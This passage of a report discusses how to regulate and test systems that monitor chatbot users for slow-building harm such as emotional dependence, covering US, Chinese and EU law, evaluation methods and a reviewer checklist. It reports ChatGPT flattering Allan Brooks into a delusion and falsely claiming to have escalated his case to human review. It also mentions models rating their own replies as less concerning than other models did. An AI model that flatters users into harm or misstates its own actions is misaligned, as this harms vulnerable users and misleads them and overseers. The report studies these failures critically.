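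New York has gone further on both monitoring and privacy. Its first companion law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025), with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. She said chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

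The bill, as quoted by AlgeriaTech, limits information about health or well-being that the chatbot acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Tracking a user's well-being over months depends on such information. But Fox Rothschild, a law firm, describes a ban on generating outputs that use the information, which is narrower than a ban on storing it. On that reading, the bill might allow a monitor that reports only to staff but prohibit a chatbot from speaking more gently to a 16-year-old because of last month's score. A service could avoid the question for minors by relying on timestamps and asking about the present.

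MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. All the laws require a response to suicidal statements, and Georgia's and Washington's also cover self-harm related to eating disorders. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. That rule concerns the chatbot's behaviour, so a company can comply without measuring whether any user has become dependent.

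Washington's companion AI law will require operators to detect certain dangers, but the state's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, generally requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs. The Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, so a dependence score may well need consent in Washington even though a suicide check will be compulsory.

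### China's rules on dependence

China comes closest to requiring providers to do what a monitor for slow-building harm would do. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude work assistants and educational tools that don't offer such interaction. Hanne's statistics chatbot might therefore be exempt in week 1 but covered by week 10.

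The full text, in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation, includes these provisions:

- Providers may not flatter users so much that they induce dependence and damage real relationships (Article 8).
- They must be able to warn users about excessive dependence (Article 10).
- They must collect an emergency or guardian contact, and notify that person if a user's life is in danger or the user faces a major financial loss (Articles 12 and 13).
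- If they find that a user tends towards excessive dependence, they must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI. They must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18).
- Users can copy and delete their chat history, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive conversations (Article 16).

The measures require only a weak response to dependence. Hanne knows she is talking to software, and her 20-minute sessions would never trigger the two-hour reminder. The measures don't define excessive dependence or set an accuracy standard for detecting it. They also require providers to identify risks while protecting privacy, but don't explain how to settle a conflict between the two. An earlier draft put more emphasis on monitoring users. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, it required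 providers to be able to identify users' states and to intervene at signs of addiction or extreme emotion.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares that draft with the laws of New York and California. According to the paper, American law leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats the relationship itself as something to regulate. The newer American rules for minors have narrowed that difference, but it remains for an adult like Hanne.

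### The GDPR and the EU AI Act

The EU has no comparable duty to look for dependence, and its general data protection law, the GDPR, makes doing so harder. Information that reveals someone's mental health is health data, which companies may process only under specific exceptions. In 2022 the EU's highest court decided that the sensitive categories include facts that data reveal only indirectly, such as a person's sexual orientation when it can be inferred from a spouse's name. A dependence score would very probably count as health data, even if the user never wrote about her health. The exception most likely to fit a chatbot company is explicit consent, which must be specific and which the user can withdraw. Another exception, for protecting someone's life, applies only when that person is incapable of consenting.

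The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A usage summary probably doesn't have such effects, but suspending Hanne's account or contacting her sister might. In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the same court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. A reviewer who approves every high score without looking therefore offers little legal protection. Hanne could also demand a copy of her score, so staff should be able to defend to her whatever they write in her file.

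The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, and requires companies that use it elsewhere to tell people. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude the analysis of written text from that definition but include the analysis of how someone types. A monitor that classifies the text of Hanne's messages is therefore not an emotion-recognition system under the Act, though one that infers sadness from her voice probably is. Chatbot providers must also disclose that their product isn't human, a requirement that starts on 2 August 2026, according to Duball.

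The detection duties and data limits most relevant to slow harm look like this:

| Law | Who is covered | Must the service look for dependence? | Main limit on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users | No, only suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No personal information in yearly reports |
| California SB 1119 | Mainly minors | Not expressly for each user | Conversational memory off by default |
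| New York's first law | All users | No, only suicidal thoughts and self-harm | None in the detection rule |
| New York S9051B | Minors | No | Limits on health and personal information from earlier sessions |
| China's measures | Users of emotional AI services | Yes, in effect | Limits on sharing and training, and a right to delete |
| GDPR | People in the EU | No | Usually explicit consent for a health score |

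Shi and colleagues want the law to address how users change over time instead of single sessions. They propose that chatbots tell users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support, and that independent auditors check whether heavy users are having less human contact. They also want to cap what chatbots remember across sessions in emotional conversations. The law can allow tracking over time and still cap memory if it distinguishes the chatbot's memory, which can deepen attachment, from a monitor's counts, which the chatbot never sees, but current American rules barely make that distinction.

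### Default or consent

Where the law leaves a choice, the main argument for monitoring everyone by default is that requiring consent could miss many of the people the monitor is meant to find. A monitor that finds 600 of the 1,500 people coming to harm among a million users would find only 200 if a third of the 1,500 consented. No study cited here has measured who would refuse, but in the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues, people with mental health conditions were more likely to drop out. Consent may also come too late. If Hanne agrees in week 12, the service may no longer have the eight ordinary weeks it needs for comparison.

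Supporters of default monitoring can add that most services already store conversations, and that many already analyse them for suicidal statements without asking each time. On this view, it is strange that a company can study a customer's habits to sell her a subscription but needs permission to notice that she is in trouble.

One argument for asking users' consent is that, among the same million users, the monitor would have to watch about 1,700 people for each correct flag, and nobody has shown that a correct flag helps. A suicide check can at least address an immediate danger, whereas the danger to Hanne is uncertain and she has time to decide for herself whether to be monitored. She confided in the chatbot to get through a breakup, and if monitoring were on by default, the company would turn what she said into a health record. Consent also makes the monitor work better, because someone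 who agreed to it has less reason to hide things and more reason to answer its questions. The psychiatric patients in Madrid and Dresden agreed to far more intrusive monitoring, although those in Dresden were paid.

The objection that the users most at risk will decline optional monitoring is serious, but it doesn't justify every kind of monitoring by default. Some may refuse because they fear what a default system would do, such as tell a parent, and forcing monitoring on them could drive them to another product. Others may refuse only because the company asks at a bad moment, so it should ask at sign-up, while they are well, and again later.

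For adults, a reasonable compromise is for each user's device to keep counts from timestamps by default, where the law allows, show the user a summary and delete everything on request. The company would need consent before it scored the text, stored a score on its servers or let a person see it. Hanne could then use her baseline whenever she chose. The drawback is that someone who ignores the summary and never consents gets no further help with slow harm. If a trial showed that responses to flags prevented a substantial share of serious harm, that drawback would be much harder to accept, and the case for a stronger default would improve.

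## Testing a monitor before and after release

A randomised trial of responding to flags takes many months and affects real users, so a company should run three less demanding tests first. Each test can show something the previous one can't.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Whether the software detects a change that the developers put there | How often it is right about real people |
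| Replay of past records | Whether and when it would have flagged real users | Whether a response would have helped them |
| Silent running | Missed cases and false alarms among current users | Whether a response helps |
| Randomised trial | Whether responding to flags reduces harm | How monitoring affects people it never flags |

### Simulated users

A large audit from February 2026, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, is a good example of what simulation can do. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression or fear of abandonment, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or relying emotionally on the chatbot. A language model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1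 to 10.

Replies generally became more concerning as the conversations went on, and did so earlier and more sharply when the simulated user wanted to depend on the chatbot. The researchers sorted the conversations into four types:

- Low risk, with almost no escalation
- Gradual escalation, with concern building up over the turns
- Early escalation, with concerning replies starting after the first turn and continuing
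- Recovery, with concern rising and then falling

These types overlap a good deal, scoring only 0.32 out of a maximum of 1 on a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate. They are still useful test cases for a monitor of the chatbot's replies, which should flag an early escalation sooner than a gradual one and lower its score during a recovery.

In another experiment, the researchers went back to the first reply rated 7 or higher, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less concerning than in the original conversation. The difference is small, but it suggests that acting early can make later replies safer.

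The title's "clinically validated" needs some qualification. Three psychiatrists wrote the user profiles, and one of them rated a third of the conversations himself, with good agreement. The other 27 raters were doctors, and none of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's and at 0.41 with each other's, so the model did about as well as a doctor at a task where doctors often disagree. The model playing the user also had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the audit can't show how often ordinary users receive them.

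The doctors found the simulated users realistic and called only 1% of exchanges clearly artificial. But they judged one exchange at a time, and the typical conversation had only eight turns, perhaps as many as Hanne would have in one evening. She had more than 200 sessions over six months. At eight exchanges per session and the same 1% rate, a simulation of those six months would contain at least 16 clearly artificial exchanges, and a detector might learn to recognise those.

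It is hard to simulate what happens to a user between sessions. A real user catches a cold, misses a Thursday session or sleeps badly, and this changes what they write. A simulated user has no life outside the chat, so the developer has to invent one. If the developer decides that lonely people write after midnight, and the monitor then detects loneliness from messages sent after midnight, the test only shows that the monitor can find a pattern the developer put there. Over months, the simulator also has to work from summaries of earlier sessions, so the character may forget things, change for no reason or stay more consistent than any real person. The simulation also has to account for users who skip three weeks, move to a rival app or quit.

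Some simulated users are instructed to decline. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) prompts a model to play a character near the beginnings of mania and to let the conversation affect the character's mental state. This is a fair way to test how a chatbot responds to mania, but the simulated decline is not evidence that the conversation would have affected a real person.

Very good results on simulated users should make a buyer suspicious. *Cogniscope* (2025) describes software that detected nearly all simulated cases of mild cognitive impairment, after 2.3 days on average. Real cognitive decline usually takes years, so the simulated patients probably differed from the healthy ones in some obvious way from the start. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a detector on only 30 generated dialogues. It sometimes recognised an unhealthy attachment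 from the user's first message, but slow-building harm is rarely that obvious at the start. Even a detector that made no mistakes on 30 dialogues could have a true error rate of nearly 10%.

Simulation is most useful for finding faults in the software. *Cogniscope* (2026), a later benchmark, includes noisy data, missing days, evidence that arrives late and kinds of user that are new to the detector. A company could make its own version more realistic by taking the records of consenting users who are well and adding a known change, such as a rise of one standard deviation starting in week 10. The natural variation would be real, and the developers would know exactly when the change began.

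### Replaying past records

In a replay, the monitor goes through old records in order, using only what was available on each date. The best-known record of this kind is the conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. They exchanged more than a million words over about 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

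Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission, using safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that the classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore), they marked more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness.

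Those percentages suggest that the behaviour was detectable, but they don't show when a monitor would first have flagged it. To find out, a team would choose a rule in advance, such as flagging a user after three days on which most replies show unwavering agreement. It would then apply the rule day by day and compare the date of the first flag with the date when Brooks began to believe in his discovery.

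The percentages also need to be compared with those for other users. Critics thought that ChatGPT at the time agreed too readily with everyone, so the same classifiers might have flagged 80% of its messages to a contented user. In that case, they would have found a fault in the product, which the company should have fixed for all its users, but they couldn't have distinguished Brooks from those other users.

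Replaying known bad cases can't measure a monitor's false alarm rate, because every person in the test came to harm. A monitor that flagged every user would catch all of them. The test may also overstate sensitivity, since the cases that reach a newspaper are usually extreme. Brooks, for example, talked to ChatGPT for about four times as long in one month as Hanne did in six.

A fair replay therefore includes a random sample of other users from the same months. Suppose the monitor flags 60 of 100 harmed users and 50 of 1,000 others. Then 55% of its flags are right, but only because the team made harmed users about 9% of the sample. If 0.15% of users were harmed, fewer than 2% of flags would be right. The team also needs an outcome for everyone in the sample, and most old records don't include questionnaires.

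Brooks's case also showed that a company can fail to act on warnings of harm, a problem that testing a classifier would not find. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the excessive validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using them. When Brooks reported serious psychological harm, a support message explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. ChatGPT had assured him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it could not do. OpenAI told Nolan that these conversations involved an earlier version, and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. A company should test the whole process, from the first signal to the reply a user receives.

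### Measures that reward early detection

Sensitivity doesn't depend on whether a flag came early or late. The eRisk competitions, in which software reads people's online posts in order and looks for signs of conditions such as depression, use measures that do. The main one is the early risk detection error (ERDE), which *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out. It gives each person a cost:

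- 0 for someone who is well and gets no flag
- *c* for someone who is well and gets a flag
- 1 for someone at risk who gets no flag
- a latency cost, between 0 and 1, for someone at risk who gets a flag after *k* posts

The latency cost depends on a deadline *o*, often 5 or 50 posts:

latency cost = 1 − 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k* − *o*))

ERDE is the average cost over everyone in the test, so lower is better. With a deadline of 50, the latency cost barely changes for most of the record and then jumps:

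| Posts read before the flag | Latency cost |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 0.01 |
| 48 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.88 |
| 55 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 1.00 |

A flag after 7 posts scores almost the same as one after 40, but a delay of ten posts around the deadline can turn a success into a near-total failure. The invented monitor flagged 8 of 10 people coming to harm and 9 of 90 others. With *c* at 0.1, its ERDE is (2 + 9 × 0.1) / 100, or 0.029, if all the correct flags come by post 40. If they all come at post 55, five posts after the deadline, its ERDE rises to 0.108. That is worse than the 0.100 scored by a monitor that never flags anyone.

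A builder should decide how many wrong uses of a response one right use outweighs, and set *c* to 1 divided by that number. The first eRisk task instead set *c* to the share of depressed people in the test, 52 out of 401, or 0.13, so one right flag outweighed about eight wrong ones. If only 0.15% of users are affected, the same rule makes one right flag outweigh 667 wrong ones, which is far too lenient for a message to Hanne's sister.

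A second measure, latency-weighted F1, was a response to ERDE's limitations, as *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) explains. A perfect system scores 1. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) gives this formula:

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median latency cost of the right flags)

That version uses ERDE's latency curve, so it has the same jump. The invented monitor has an F1 of 0.59. Its latency-weighted score is 0.52 if its median correct flag comes at post 48, but 0.07 if that flag comes at post 52. A gentler curve would avoid this. Using the median causes a separate problem. If five of the eight correct flags come at post 10 and three at post 500, the median is still post 10, so the late flags don't lower the score.

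Systems' rankings can change with the deadline. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) reports a competition task in which one system had the best ERDE with a deadline of 30 and another with a deadline of 5. A company that picks the deadline after seeing the results can make its monitor look better than it is.

These measures count posts from the start of the record, which is their most serious problem for slow harm. If Hanne sends ten messages per session, she reaches her fiftieth in week 2, seven weeks before her partner leaves, so every correct flag would count as late. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests giving each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour. This would be fairer, but somebody would have to decide when the risk became visible.

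A company could more simply report the number of weeks between each flag and the start of the harm event, along with sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate. The 2026 *Cogniscope* benchmark similarly uses days from onset and false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The company should say how many people it flagged before the event started, how many within the following four weeks, and how many later or never.

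### Running the monitor silently

In silent running, the monitor scores current users but nobody acts on its flags, as in the hospital test of the second Epic sepsis model. The company also sends monthly questionnaires to a random sample of users for, say, six months, and the people who process the answers don't see the flags. Comparing the answers with the flags gives the first reliable estimate of false alarms with the current chatbot and its actual users. Silent running also shows how many cases reviewers would receive and whether flags arrive on time when some of the data are late.

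During a silent period, when nobody acts on the monitor's flags, the company may watch people get worse without helping them. Suicidal statements must therefore still get the usual immediate response, anyone who asks for human help should get it, and participants should know that nobody is acting on the slower signals. With those protections and a fixed end date, a silent period seems justifiable because nobody yet knows whether the flags are right or whether the responses help.

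A company that skips this step will have a harder time measuring the monitor's accuracy later, because once staff respond to flags, a case where they prevented harm can look like a false alarm. Suppose 100 flagged users are heading for harm and staff prevent it for 30 of them. The records will show only 70 correct flags, even though all 100 were correct. A more effective response would make the monitor look even less accurate.

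### A randomised trial of acting on flags

A trial can separate the two. Whenever the monitor flags a consenting user, software randomly assigns that person to either the planned response or the ordinary service. Both groups answer the same questionnaires, and the main outcome is the share of each group that has a harm event in the six months after the flag.

The trial should start with users flagged by both the first and second checks. If 16% of them would otherwise come to harm, and the response reduces that to 12%, the trial needs about 1,180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it instead enrolled people flagged by the first check alone, of whom 1.2% are coming to harm, it would need about 18,000 in each group to detect the same one-quarter reduction.

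The company should test one response at a time, unlike the British psychotherapy trial, which combined signals with training and supervision. The company should also count how many users felt insulted by the response, stopped confiding in the chatbot or left the service. A usage summary may not be worth sending if it prevents a few harm events but drives away many lonely people.

A trial among flagged users can't show whether people hide their feelings because they know about the monitor. To find that out, the company would have to offer monitoring to a random half of new users and compare everyone in the two halves, including those who decline.

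Testing has to continue after release because the chatbot and its users change. Whenever the company updates a detector, it can run the new version on a fixed set of old records. It can also send questionnaires to a new random sample of users every few months. To check that a mild response still helps, it could delay that response for a small random group of users who have agreed to this.

### Faults that make a monitor look better than it is

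Test data often contain weeks from the same people whose records trained the detector. If a user's odd-numbered weeks are in the training data and their even-numbered weeks are in the test data, the detector may learn to recognise that person's writing instead of their decline. The team should put all of each person's data in one set or the other, and preferably test on data from a later period too.

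A detector can also learn a shortcut from how researchers assembled the data. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* reports that depressed users in the eRisk data had written about 2.6 times as much text as the others at every stage. A detector could find many of them by counting words, but that might not work on a chatbot whose heaviest users are students.

Tuning thresholds on the test events inflates the results, as in the Madrid study. The remedy is to finalize every setting and publish the plan before anyone looks at the test data.

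If the team dates harm too late, the monitor's flags will look earlier than they were. Hanne's harm event began in week 16, but the team couldn't confirm it until week 20. If the team uses the later date, a flag in week 18 will appear to come two weeks before the harm instead of two weeks after it. Even week 16 may be too late, because a questionnaire given every four weeks can only place a change within a four-week period.

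The last common fault is assuming that people who stop answering questionnaires are unharmed. Suppose 10 people come to harm, and 4 of them stop answering before the questionnaires show it. The monitor flags 4 of the 6 who stayed and 1 of the 4 who left, so its true sensitivity is 50%. If the team assumes that the 4 who left are fine, it will report 67%. The team should instead calculate sensitivity twice, once assuming that everyone who left came to harm and once assuming that nobody did, and try to reach some of the people who left another way.

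### How many people a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people who come to harm. For a sensitivity *p* and a margin of error *d*, with 95% confidence, the required number is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 369 harm events (3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025). If 0.15% of users are affected, finding 369 of them takes about 246,000 users. If only 39% of participants finish, as in the 981-person trial, the company would have to recruit about 630,000. On an app where 10.5% of users are harmed, about 3,500 participants who finish would be enough.

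False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cases, because nearly everyone in the sample is unaffected. Estimating a false-positive rate of 5% to within 1 point takes about 1,800 unaffected people. A small company can therefore measure its monitor's false-positive rate long before it can measure how many affected users the monitor misses.

Interviewing everyone the monitor flags but only a sample of the rest saves money, but it can leave the monitor's sensitivity very uncertain. In the earlier example of a million users, the monitor correctly flagged 600 people and missed 900. If clinicians interviewed 10,000 unflagged users, they would expect to find about nine missed cases. By chance, they could easily find four or 17 instead, so the estimated sensitivity could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%.

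Estimating sensitivity separately for particular groups also requires large samples. Even with a margin of error of 10 points, each estimate requires about 93 harm events, or 62,000 users, in that group. But an overall figure can hide a serious problem in one group. If a monitor wrongly flags 4% of native speakers and 14% of people writing in a second language, and the second group makes up a tenth of users, the overall rate is only 5%.

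Such differences are likely. Emotion classifiers have wrongly detected anger more often in African American English than in General American English. Hanne's score would give points to an autistic user who asks for the wording of every message because it makes conversations easier, and to someone with chronic pain who is awake most nights.

### A checklist for an outside reviewer

Adler warns, in a remark quoted by Santa Clara University, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. A reviewer from outside the company should therefore ask for the underlying counts and do the following:

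1. Read the definition of harm and check when the company fixed it. No signal used by the monitor should also count as proof that a flag was right.
2. Find out what each percentage counts. Convert rates per message or per day into the share of unaffected people flagged in a year.
3. Ask for starting figures as well as improvements, which OpenAI left out when it reported its gains on difficult tests.
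4. Confirm that nobody's records are in both the training and test data, and that the thresholds were final before the test.
5. Count the harm events and work out the margin of error. A sensitivity based on 20 events is little more than a guess.
6. Recalculate the results with everyone who quit counted as harmed.
7. Compare the date of each flag with the start of the harm, and check how the company chose that date.
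8. Compare missed cases and false alarms by age, language and disability. If a group is too small for a reliable figure, the company should say so and limit what it does to people in that group. It should ask about disability only with consent, and never infer it from the chats.
9. Pick flagged and unflagged cases at random and read them, where users have agreed. The company's own examples will probably be its clearest ones.
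10. Check which model labelled the test conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models rated their own replies as less concerning than other models did.
11. Send a test case through the whole system on a weekend and look in the logs to see who received it. The chatbot's assurance that it has alerted someone is worthless as evidence.
12. Ask for the results of a randomised trial, including the people it made worse. If there hasn't been one, the company has no good evidence that its responses help.
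13. Check that the tested versions of the chatbot and the monitor are the ones now in use, and find out who can switch the monitor off if it starts flagging the wrong people.
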